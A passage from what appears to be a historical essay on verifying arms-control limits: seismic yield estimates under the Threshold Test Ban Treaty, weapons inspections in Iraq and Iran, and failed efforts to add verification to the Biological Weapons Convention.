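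With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when measured by the same method. Measurements vary around the true value, so if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will appear slightly too large. The negotiators had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because a weapon could turn out more powerful than its designers had predicted.

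The largest explosions in Kazakhstan also raised suspicion because they grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit before then, it must have been exceeding it afterwards. Other seismologists suggested instead that it had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Otto Nuttli (1988) used Lg waves to estimate that the largest Novaya Zemlya explosion since April 1976 had a yield of 145 kilotons, although he had to assume that the Nevada formula for those waves worked elsewhere.

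Statistical studies of the whole Soviet testing record supported the critics of the charge. They found that the Soviet Union was observing some yield limit, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. One of the first such studies came from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to be lenient towards Moscow.

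### How accurate was accurate enough?

Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, told senators in early 1987 that seismic estimates had an uncertainty factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000.

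The odds for repeated tests assume independent errors, but an error in the bias correction affects every test at the site in the same direction. If the right correction is 0.4 and analysts subtract 0.6, then by the formulas above, tests of nearly 280 kilotons would look like lawful tests of 150. Analysts could remove that error by measuring an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site, but not by collecting more recordings from Norway.

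The United States had also raised its standard. In 1974 officials had considered an uncertainty factor of two adequate, using a lower level of statistical confidence than they did later. By 1987 the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected that it chose this figure because it claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX, a new American system for measuring explosions at the test site.

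### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was the first to get instruments near the Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The aim, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to ending tests, and also to improve yield estimates. In July American scientists left to set up the first station at Karkaralinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986).

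At first the seismologists measured background noise, because the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. Soviet scientists also set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site, and the instruments clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 km away. The recording was direct evidence of how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but it could not settle the dispute over large yields, because a test at the treaty limit would be 15,000 times larger.

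*Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the project with getting the official talks moving and showing that the American accusations were mistaken. The first claim is plausible, because Soviet officials had resisted foreign observers near their military sites for years, but in 1987 they invited the American government to measure explosions at Semipalatinsk. The second claim is overstated, because the project had only a few stations, which had mostly recorded noise and small explosions.

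The invitation was evidence that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. Once the Americans knew how magnitude related to yield at Semipalatinsk, they could recalculate the yield of every earlier test there. A government that had been cheating for ten years would have run a considerable risk of being caught.

### Two explosions and a cable

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure an explosion at each other's test site, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from each country visited the other's site in January to prepare. Both countries then measured the American explosion, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

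In CORRTEX, the American method, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, short-circuiting it. Instruments on the surface track how quickly the undamaged part of the cable gets shorter, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield.

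Scientists could already estimate a test's yield more accurately than with the cable, to within about 10%, by analysing the explosion's radioactive products. But they may need to know something about the weapon's design to do this, which makes the method a poor choice for inspecting a rival. The cable could measure the shock wave without revealing as much about the bomb.

The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using it only to calibrate the Soviet site. It expected seismic estimates to be just as accurate after calibration, without foreign crews at each test. Seismographs could also monitor smaller explosions and help detect tests elsewhere, whereas CORRTEX could measure only explosions the host country had announced.

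Seismologists later estimated the Soviet explosion of 14 September at about 112 kilotons. But one calibration explosion could not represent the whole site. In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for many of their older tests, and Ringdal (1989) compared some of these yields with recordings from Norway. He found that Lg waves could give very accurate yields, but that P-wave magnitudes differed systematically between the north-eastern and south-western parts of one testing area. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* reported that adding the Soviet figures barely changed a formula that seismologists had derived without them. The published tests predated the treaty, so they supported the method of estimating yields but did not directly prove that later tests were lawful.

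In June 1990 the two governments replaced the treaty's original protocol with a much more demanding one. A country planning a test above 50 kilotons had to let the other side measure it with cables or record it at designated seismic stations in the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site and take rock samples. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

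### What designers could still do

The limit stopped both countries from testing their most powerful weapons at full yield. In 1976 the White House pointed out in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* that both had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty reduced the explosive force of new warheads that designers could test.

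But the treaty limited only the yield of tests, so a country could still develop weapons with higher yields. In a hydrogen bomb, the first stage is a relatively small fission explosion that sets off the second stage, which can supply most of the energy. Designers could test the first stage fully and the second at reduced yield, then calculate how the complete weapon would perform. In the 1980s, while observing the limit, the United States developed the W88 warhead, which has a published yield of about 475 kilotons, for its Trident II submarine missile.

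Better missile guidance also made high yields less necessary. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close to a hardened silo needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. With that improvement in accuracy, a 150-kiloton warhead, which engineers could lawfully test at full yield, could replace a 1.2-megaton one.

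The two governments had also promised to keep the number of tests to a minimum, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no decline in testing. It concluded in 1988 that restricting tests had not prevented either country from developing new types of warheads and bombs.

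## 1991–2026: Inspecting weapons research in Iraq and Iran

In 1988 American scientists measured a single Soviet test, using equipment that both governments had agreed on. Three years later, inspectors in Iraq could enter laboratories without warning, read the staff's papers, question the people who wrote them and trace what they had bought. Iraq had little choice because it had just lost a war over Kuwait. Germany and Japan had been in a similar position under occupation, but Iraq kept its own government, which hid as much as it could. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear research through negotiation in 2015, and it gave inspectors less freedom than Iraq had.

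### What the resolutions banned

On 3 April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material around the world.

Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons along with "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities related thereto". The nuclear clause used similar words. Strictly speaking, the Council banned research facilities rather than research itself. For missiles with a range of more than 150 km, it listed only repair and production facilities, though Iraq also had to promise not to "develop" such missiles. An Iraqi designing a missile on paper therefore could not be sure whether the work was banned,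 much like an American laser engineer under the ABM Treaty.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991) followed in August, after Iraq had obstructed the inspectors. It demanded full disclosure and ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. In October the Council told the IAEA to carry out a monitoring plan whose annex finally named research, listing "research and development" first in its definition of a banned activity. The annex indefinitely banned work on enrichment and weapon design. It also banned fusion experiments, particle accelerators and most research on radiation physics until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

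Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, reprint the annex and wrongly claim that arms control agreements before these resolutions had always excluded research and development. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned development since 1972, and the ABM Treaty had banned developing and testing mobile defences. There was also a precedent for banning research in the narrow sense, because the Allies had forbidden all atomic energy research in Japan in 1947.

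The research ban was new because the Security Council had imposed it on a state that still governed itself, with a list detailed enough for an inspector to use. But Iraq accepted it as a condition of ending a war, so it is weak evidence of what states will agree to freely. Erkman and colleagues mention a better example, the Treaty of Pelindaba (1996), in which African states promised not to conduct research on nuclear explosive devices. Its research ban covers only those devices, not fusion or accelerators.

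### The documents in the car park

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad twice a year. They saw only the parts Iraq had declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts these at little more than a quarter of the site.

The first team under the new rules arrived in May 1991 and found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the photographs and helped identify Tarmiya as a plant that enriched uranium with powerful magnets, a method the United States had dropped after the war. In June a second team photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment out of the back of a military camp while guards held the rest of the team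 at the front gate. On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but still denied working on a weapon.

One clue had been available since 1979, when an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked how its staff had built an unusual large magnet. Andre Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium. The colleague who had answered the engineer's questions saw little cause for concern because he had shared only published information. Gsponer was right, but he is the main source for the story, and nobody has counted the visitors who asked similar questions for innocent reasons.

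In September, intelligence led the sixth IAEA team to two buildings in central Baghdad that were full of documents. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of extracts from the agency's later reports, Iraqi officials took back most of the papers for about six hours on 23 September. They later said they had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove those of the weapon-design group, but they missed some.

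The inspectors refused to hand over a second set of documents, so Iraq would not let them leave the car park with it. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the stand-off lasted four days and ended after the Security Council threatened enforcement action. The papers included organisation charts, payrolls and a progress report on weapon design. They showed that the Al Atheer site, which Iraq had described as a centre for producing materials, was meant for developing and making nuclear weapons.

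Iraq admitted on 14 October that it had done research on weapon design, and a week later it admitted the purpose of Al Atheer. Even then, the IAEA reported, Iraqi officials said they had designed the site for general materials research as well as for weapons work, which would begin once the government decided to go ahead. That may well have been true. Inspectors established the site's weapons purpose from a progress report, and could not have done so by touring the building, because much of the equipment would have suited either kind of work.

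The documents also made interviews more useful, since questioning worked best when the inspectors already had something to check the answers against. After the fourth inspection, the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991) said that very close questioning had produced a wealth of information, although the Iraqis were reluctant to name their suppliers. Years later, Iraqi officials denied that their intelligence service had any part in the nuclear programme, until the IAEA (1997) confronted them with copies of the papers.

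### Food for bacteria

Iraq told the first biological inspectors in August 1991 that it had done some defensive research. According to extracts in FAS, it claimed to have produced only ten basic papers on three kinds of bacteria. The claim made sense for Iraq, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, and research that produced only a few papers would not need a factory.

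Visits to the sites did not disprove this account, and a 1994 inspection wrongly cleared Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for producing biological weapons. According to CBW Events, the inspection report concluded that the plant could not make such weapons because it lacked proper containment, the equipment that keeps dangerous microbes from escaping. This reasoning apparently depended on Iraq following the safety standards of a Western laboratory. The report, which infuriated some of the team, added that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological work.

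The better evidence came from purchases. Bacteria grow in nutrient mixtures called growth media, which hospitals also use to diagnose infections. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of media before 1991 and that monitors found 22 tonnes of it unused. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospital laboratories. But by its own figures, hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 42 tonnes would have lasted more than 200 years, and powdered media keep for only a few years.

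The inspectors could treat this as bookkeeping:

unexplained amount = imports − lawful use − remaining stock

At 200 kg a year, hospitals would have used 1.4 tonnes in seven years. Subtracting that and the 22 tonnes in storage from 42 tonnes leaves 18.6 tonnes unexplained. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991. FAS's *Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID)*, a page on the body that placed the orders, notes that the packaging did not suit hospitals either.

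In December 1994, UNSCOM also checked Iraq's purchases by asking a handful of governments about sales of biological materials to the country. The news agency JTA, citing intelligence experts quoted in the New York Times, reported that Israel supplied copies of records for ten tons of growth media from a British company.

The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records Iraq's leaders discussing in February how UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, might interpret the biological file. In its June report, UNSCOM (1995) said Iraq was offering to resolve the biological questions only after the inspectors had closed all the others. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

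That denial lasted six weeks. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq released a large number of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden* says Iraq had deployed these weapons before the 1991 war. Iraq had already confessed to production before Kamel left, under pressure over the import figures, so he deserves much of the credit for exposing the weapons but not, as people sometimes say, the whole programme.

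The method had a serious limit, because it could detect production but could miss small-scale research. Suppose the inspectors could measure hospital use to within 10%, or 20 kg a year. They would notice a programme that needed tonnes of media, but the 5 kg needed by a few researchers would fall within the margin of error. If Iraq had told the truth about its ten papers, or had stopped at secret research of that size, its purchases would have looked ordinary.

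### Monitoring without a known programme

UNSCOM wanted a complete history of Iraq's past work so that it could monitor future work. UNSCOM (1995) explained that monitors inside Iraq should concentrate on techniques Iraqi scientists had already mastered, because they could restart those unaided, and that import monitors should watch for what Iraq could not make itself.

The IAEA's nuclear monitoring, in full operation from August 1994, combined unannounced visits with interviews, environmental samples and aerial photographs. In 1997, at the agency's request, Iraq also reported on its research sites' managers, budgets, customers, technical reports and planned work for the next year. The Allied Control Council had demanded much the same information from German laboratories in 1946.

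That autumn Iraq's dispute with the UN kept the IAEA out for 23 days. After its inspectors returned and carried out more than 40 inspections, the agency judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done any banned nuclear work while they were away (United Nations, *IAEA calls it 'highly unlikely' that Iraq engaged in proscribed activities*, 1997). The judgement is persuasive for enrichment plants, which are hard to build or move in three weeks, but much less so for calculations, because a physicist could have worked on a weapon design for 23 days and then put the notebook away.

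In extracts from its 1998 report reproduced by FAS, the IAEA distinguished between finding "no indication" of banned work and showing that there was none. It thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components, and noted that the country still had its experienced scientists. The inspectors left in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and returned for less than four months in the winter of 2002–03.

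### What the survey found after 2003

After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of mostly American, British and Australian specialists, searched the country for weapons. It could question captured officials without interference from a hostile government. Its main report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, lets readers compare what the inspectors had believed with what existed.

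| Field | What UN inspectors believed by early 2003 | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revived programme | Iraq ended the programme in 1991; a scientist had buried centrifuge documents and parts in his garden |
| Biological | Iraq had not proved that it had destroyed its agents | Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991–92; no sign of a weapons programme after 1996 |
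| Chemical | Iraq had not accounted for many munitions and much agent | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991, apart from some old shells; its intelligence service ran small secret laboratories for poisons |
| Missiles | One new missile exceeded the 150 km limit | Confirmed; engineers had also designed missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km |

The inspectors had worried too much about stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove later that they were gone. Hussein Kamel had told inspectors about the destruction in a three-hour interview, recorded in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), but they could hardly end their investigation on the word of a man who had helped to run the deception. Even so, their assessment was much better than that of the American intelligence agencies, which had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding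 its nuclear programme.

Most of what the inspectors missed was small: a buried collection of papers and parts, laboratories that made poisons for an intelligence service, and missile designs that never reached production. The survey found no plan to use the poison laboratories for chemical weapons on a military scale, though it thought they would have been a good place to hide such research. The IAEA's guess about documents and components was right. About eight years of inspections, the most intrusive any functioning state has accepted, stopped Iraq from making weapons but did not find every piece of work that might one day have helped it make them.

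### Declared research and the South Korean experiments

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA's members to expand ordinary inspections. Standard safeguards track nuclear material, so a laboratory that tests enrichment equipment without uranium does not have to report it. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap, and more than 140 states have since brought a version into force.

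Under the protocol, a state must declare the location and general nature of fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, even when the work uses no nuclear material. The fuel cycle covers the steps from preparing uranium to handling spent reactor fuel. For research that the state does not fund, authorise or control, the duty covers only the most sensitive subjects, mainly enrichment and plutonium separation, and the state must make every reasonable effort to report it. The state must also describe its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. If the IAEA has a question about a declaration, it can visit, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. The host may protect commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

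The duty to declare research covers the development of a "process or system" and excludes theoretical and basic research. A state must therefore declare an engineer's work spinning an empty centrifuge to improve its bearings, but not a mathematician's general study of how gases flow. Designing a bomb also falls outside the definition, because a bomb is not part of the fuel cycle, so the protocol gives inspectors a better view of research on making the material for a weapon than of research on the weapon itself.

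South Korea brought its protocol into force in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declarations, it told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 0.2 grams, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a maximum of 77%. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about the laser experiments when they took place.

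Both sets of experiments had used nuclear material, so the older safeguards already required South Korea to report them. The protocol helped indirectly, by forcing officials to ask their laboratories what they had been doing and giving inspectors the right to check the answers. In November the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The quantities were small, the country had cooperated and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The case is encouraging for declarations, but South Korea wanted to be believed, and a government with an active secret programme would have left the experiments out of its declaration.

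### Counting Iran's test centrifuges

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal restricted the number of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it. It also restricted research on better centrifuges, because more efficient machines could have produced material for a bomb faster and in a smaller building. The main research caps were to last ten years.

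| Model | Testing allowed |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | With uranium, on one machine and one linked group of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | With uranium, on one machine |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | With uranium, on single machines and "intermediate" groups; up to 30 machines after eight and a half years |
| IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7 | Without uranium, on up to two single machines of each model |

The deal allowed Iran to test centrifuges with uranium only at one pilot plant, at Natanz, and did not allow it to accumulate enriched uranium from the tests. Iran also promised to build and test only the models named in the deal. Inspectors could visit the plant, recognise each model and count the machines. They also monitored stocks of the main rotating parts, which would have made it harder for Iran to build extra machines for a secret laboratory. The limits did not cover theoretical work, so an engineer could still calculate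 how a new model might perform.

For an inspector, this is close to an ideal research limit. Centrifuge designers need to run real machines for long periods, first singly and then in groups, and the negotiators limited those steps. The weakest point was the word "intermediate", for which the published text gave no number, so inspectors could count the machines but could not clearly tell whether there were too many. In May 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 machines and that discussions about them were continuing.

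By then the United States had left the deal, in May 2018, and Iran was about to stop observing parts of it. Iran abandoned the research caps in September 2019. If the parties had revived the deal, Iran could have dismantled its new centrifuges, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned from running them.

### Section T

Section T, a page of the deal, limited research on the weapon itself. Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also promised not to develop or acquire certain explosive systems, instruments for observing explosive tests, or neutron sources, though the deal's supervisory commission could approve some of this equipment for other purposes.

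Section T gave no method for checking most of this. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that his agency's tools were limited. He said Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate to police the section. American officials and some former inspectors replied that the agency was responsible for monitoring the whole deal, could ask Iran to declare relevant equipment, and could visit the sites that held it.

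They had a reasonable legal argument, because the deal let the IAEA request access to undeclared places if it suspected a violation. Iran and the inspectors then had 14 days to agree on terms, the commission had another seven to advise, and Iran had three to comply, for a total of 24 days. Traces of uranium can survive much longer than that, but a computer file can be deleted in seconds. Programs similar to those that simulate nuclear weapons also have lawful uses in mining and conventional weapons research. From late 2017 the IAEA reported that it was continuing to monitor Section T, without explaining how it checked for simulations.

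Iran's past offers some evidence of what such checks can find. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some had continued afterwards. It found that the activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and it found no credible signs of any after 2009. The agency also judged that Iranian scientists had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Iran denied doing the modelling.

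The IAEA learned about this modelling mainly from documents that governments gave it years later. Physical inspection revealed less. The agency suspected that explosives work had taken place at Parchin, a military site, but Iran did extensive rebuilding and cleaning there before allowing sampling in 2015. The IAEA said this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened at the site.

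In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of files from the old programme from a warehouse in Tehran. The files helped the IAEA choose new places to examine, and samples from several of them contained uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. In May 2025 the agency concluded that some of these places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors could still confirm work with uranium about two decades later because it had left particles behind, but for evidence of simulations they depended on someone handing over or stealing the files.

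### Access after the 2025 war

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which required it to declare research that used no nuclear material. In June 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. The agency later said that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges and their parts. Tracking that production had been one of the best safeguards against a secret laboratory.

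In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three of the most important sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in August, and a September agreement was supposed to restore wider access, but Iran declared it void in November. By early 2026 inspectors had visited the sites that escaped attack, but not the bombed enrichment plants. The IAEA could not say what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

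The parties no longer agreed on which research limits applied. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of older UN resolutions in September 2025, which order Iran to suspend all enrichment work, "including research and development". Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and said the 2015 restrictions had expired in October. If the European governments were right, Iran was under a stricter research limit than it had accepted in 2015, at a time when inspectors could check far less.

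## 1991–2026: Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no undefeated country was likely to accept. In September 1991, a month after the first biological inspection there, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva and considered whether a milder form of verification could work by consent. The American government was among those that doubted it could, so the conference asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures only from a scientific and technical standpoint, rather than opening negotiations.

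### Twenty-one measures

VEREX met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its members listed 21 measures, ranging from reading scientific journals to stationing inspectors permanently at a site. They asked how much each would reveal, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how far it would disturb research or expose company secrets. A paper by India, the Netherlands and Sweden gave them the terms sensitivity (the chance that a measure detects a violation when there is one) and specificity (the chance that it raises no alarm when there isn't).

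VEREX's *Report* (1993) rates the measures in words rather than figures. These are some of the judgements:

| Measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading publications | Cheap, and disturbs nobody | States are unlikely to publish banned work |
| Satellite images | Cover large areas | Microbiology has few distinctive outward signs |
| Sampling outside the fence | Some value near open-air test sites | Low chance of collecting anything relevant |
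| Declarations | Give a baseline for other checks | No state is likely to declare a violation |
| Identifying key equipment | Experts can learn a great deal | Most equipment is dual-use, and hosts can move portable items |
| Auditing records on site | Links people, events and materials | Unlikely to settle a question by itself |
| Sampling inside the site | Can identify a microbe | Finding nothing does not rule out banned work |

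The experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying. Satellites, aircraft and trade data could help detect production and stockpiling, but the experts did not list them as useful for detecting development. For development, they relied on declarations, publications, samples, records and conversations with staff, most of which require someone to enter the building. VEREX thought that only a very small facility could manage without a system of records, but a secret research team might well be that small, so inspectors might find no records to check.

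### What a combination adds

VEREX favoured using several measures together and examined five combinations as examples. Declarations appeared in more of the experts' suggested combinations than any other measure. VEREX thought them especially useful when combined with what others could learn from a state's publications and trade.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent measures each raise an alarm at 60% of weapons laboratories and 20% of lawful ones. One alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by three, and three alarms multiply them by 27. Three alarms would therefore raise the chance that a laboratory is illegal from 10% to 75%, a large gain from three poor measures. But a lawful laboratory has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of setting off at least one alarm, so inspectors who followed up every alarm would spend much of their time at lawful sites.

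The measures may not be independent either. A single explanation, such as a vaccine programme, could account for the culture tanks, the purchases and the microbes in the samples, whether or not it was true. VEREX acknowledged that combining measures could worsen some of their limitations, but still concluded by consensus that some measures would strengthen the Convention.

### Russians at Pfizer

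Meanwhile, Britain and the United States were trying out inspections in the Soviet Union and then Russia. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits, starting with the first ones to Soviet institutes in January 1991, and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

The Soviet Union wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 its team toured four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas the visitors saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) and derelict lines for filling weapons, all left over from the programme that Nixon had ended. They claimed that the United States was keeping that programme in reserve. Kelly thought they were obviously trying to match the charges against their own side.

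In September 1992 the three governments agreed on formal terms for the visits. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. That November, American and British observers attended a Russian inquiry into Vladimir Pasechnik's old institute. The observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

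In October 1993 and January 1994 the American and British team visited four Russian sites. At three it found evidence of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapon-filling lines. At the fourth, Obolensk, the team was mainly looking for signs that Russia had dismantled equipment, and Kelly reports that some dismantling took place. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner rather than by its fence, so when two organisations shared a compound, the team could enter the second only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

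Russian visitors then went to two Pfizer sites and a government animal-disease laboratory in the United States, and to a vaccine company in Liverpool. One Pfizer site, in Indiana, had been an anthrax weapons plant in the Second World War, and what remained of the plant clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The Liverpool company had government advisers with it and comfortably handled the Russians' requests. The Russians had suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops.

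Reciprocity was contentious because the two sides had unequal grounds for suspicion. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate a known violation, and if each side made the same number of visits, they would use up theirs long before they had seen every Russian site that worried them. They also never settled whether Russia should receive as many visits as each of them or as many as both together. But Russian officials could hardly have persuaded their own institutes to admit foreigners without something in return. Kelly conceded that reciprocity at least kept the process going.

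The three governments never reached the further agreement needed for visits to military sites. The talks stalled over the rules for visits, equal treatment and access to facilities in other countries. The United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia gave its own that October, but the other two thought it fell well short. Outsiders could not tell whether Russia's military laboratories were hiding weapons work or just ordinary military secrets. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the process and got no reply.

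The visits had confirmed what Pasechnik told the British about the sites the teams visited. But each team reported only to its own government, and the reports were still secret when Kelly wrote. The three countries never produced a joint finding that anyone else could use.

### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1994 the Convention's parties created an Ad Hoc Group to turn VEREX's ideas into a text. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), its mandate was to consider measures, "including possible verification measures", for a legally binding instrument. The measures were supposed to be reliable but intrude as little as possible. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who had chaired VEREX, led this group too, and in March 2001 he circulated a compromise draft of about 200 pages.

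Under Tóth's draft, each state would declare its biodefence programme, its highest-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that worked with listed microbes or could produce them in quantity. Officials from a new international organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, to check whether the declarations were accurate. The host state would largely decide what the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear, other states could ask for an explanation and, failing that, propose a visit.

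A state with more serious suspicions could have requested an investigation after an alleged attack, a strange outbreak of disease or evidence of banned work at a particular facility, whether or not the accused state had declared that facility. Investigating a facility would have required approval from a majority of the organisation's executive council. Permanent members of the Security Council would have had no veto over these requests, although they could veto requests made under the Convention itself. The organisation would also have had its own permanent staff, which the Convention lacked.

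The draft would have made it easier to ask about some research without putting any new limit on research. This applied mainly to biodefence, where the Convention's exception for protective work had always been hardest to police.

### The American objections

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft. Other governments knew that the United States was critical, but few had expected it to reject the whole format of the negotiations too (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*).

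Mahley argued first that the protocol would not catch cheats. The draft capped visits at 120 a year worldwide. If states had declared a hypothetical 2,400 sites, each would have had a 5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years. Visitors would have given two weeks' notice and seen what the host chose to show them. Random visits would not have included undeclared sites.

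Supporters replied that the visits were meant to keep declarations accurate, and that investigations would deal with hidden sites. This is a fair answer, but it depends on someone having enough evidence to request an investigation, and in the Soviet case getting that evidence took a defector.

The second American objection was that visits would expose company secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. VEREX recorded that all three governments found the access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Kelly thought the Russian visits to Pfizer were unlikely to have done so either, though they had been uncomfortable.

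These trials are useful evidence, but there were few of them, and the governments that ran them also evaluated them. The inspectors had no hidden violation to find, so the trials could not measure how often inspectors would detect a real one. Alarm at Pfizer had already spread through the American drug industry, whose trade association became hostile to inspections. Kelly counted this among the reasons for the American rejection.

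The US government also feared for its biodefence secrets. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed some of them. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist could, and was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all this work was defensive, and it may well have been, but Washington would surely have wanted an explanation if Russia had built the same bomblets. According to diplomatic sources cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002), the United States had not mentioned the work in its annual reports to the other parties.

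A protocol can be both too weak and too intrusive when Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe. The United States was therefore not necessarily inconsistent in making both complaints, even though Tóth had weakened his text partly to satisfy American demands. But the trade-off may not have been that severe in 2001, since many American allies had their own drug companies and biodefence laboratories and were still willing to accept the text.

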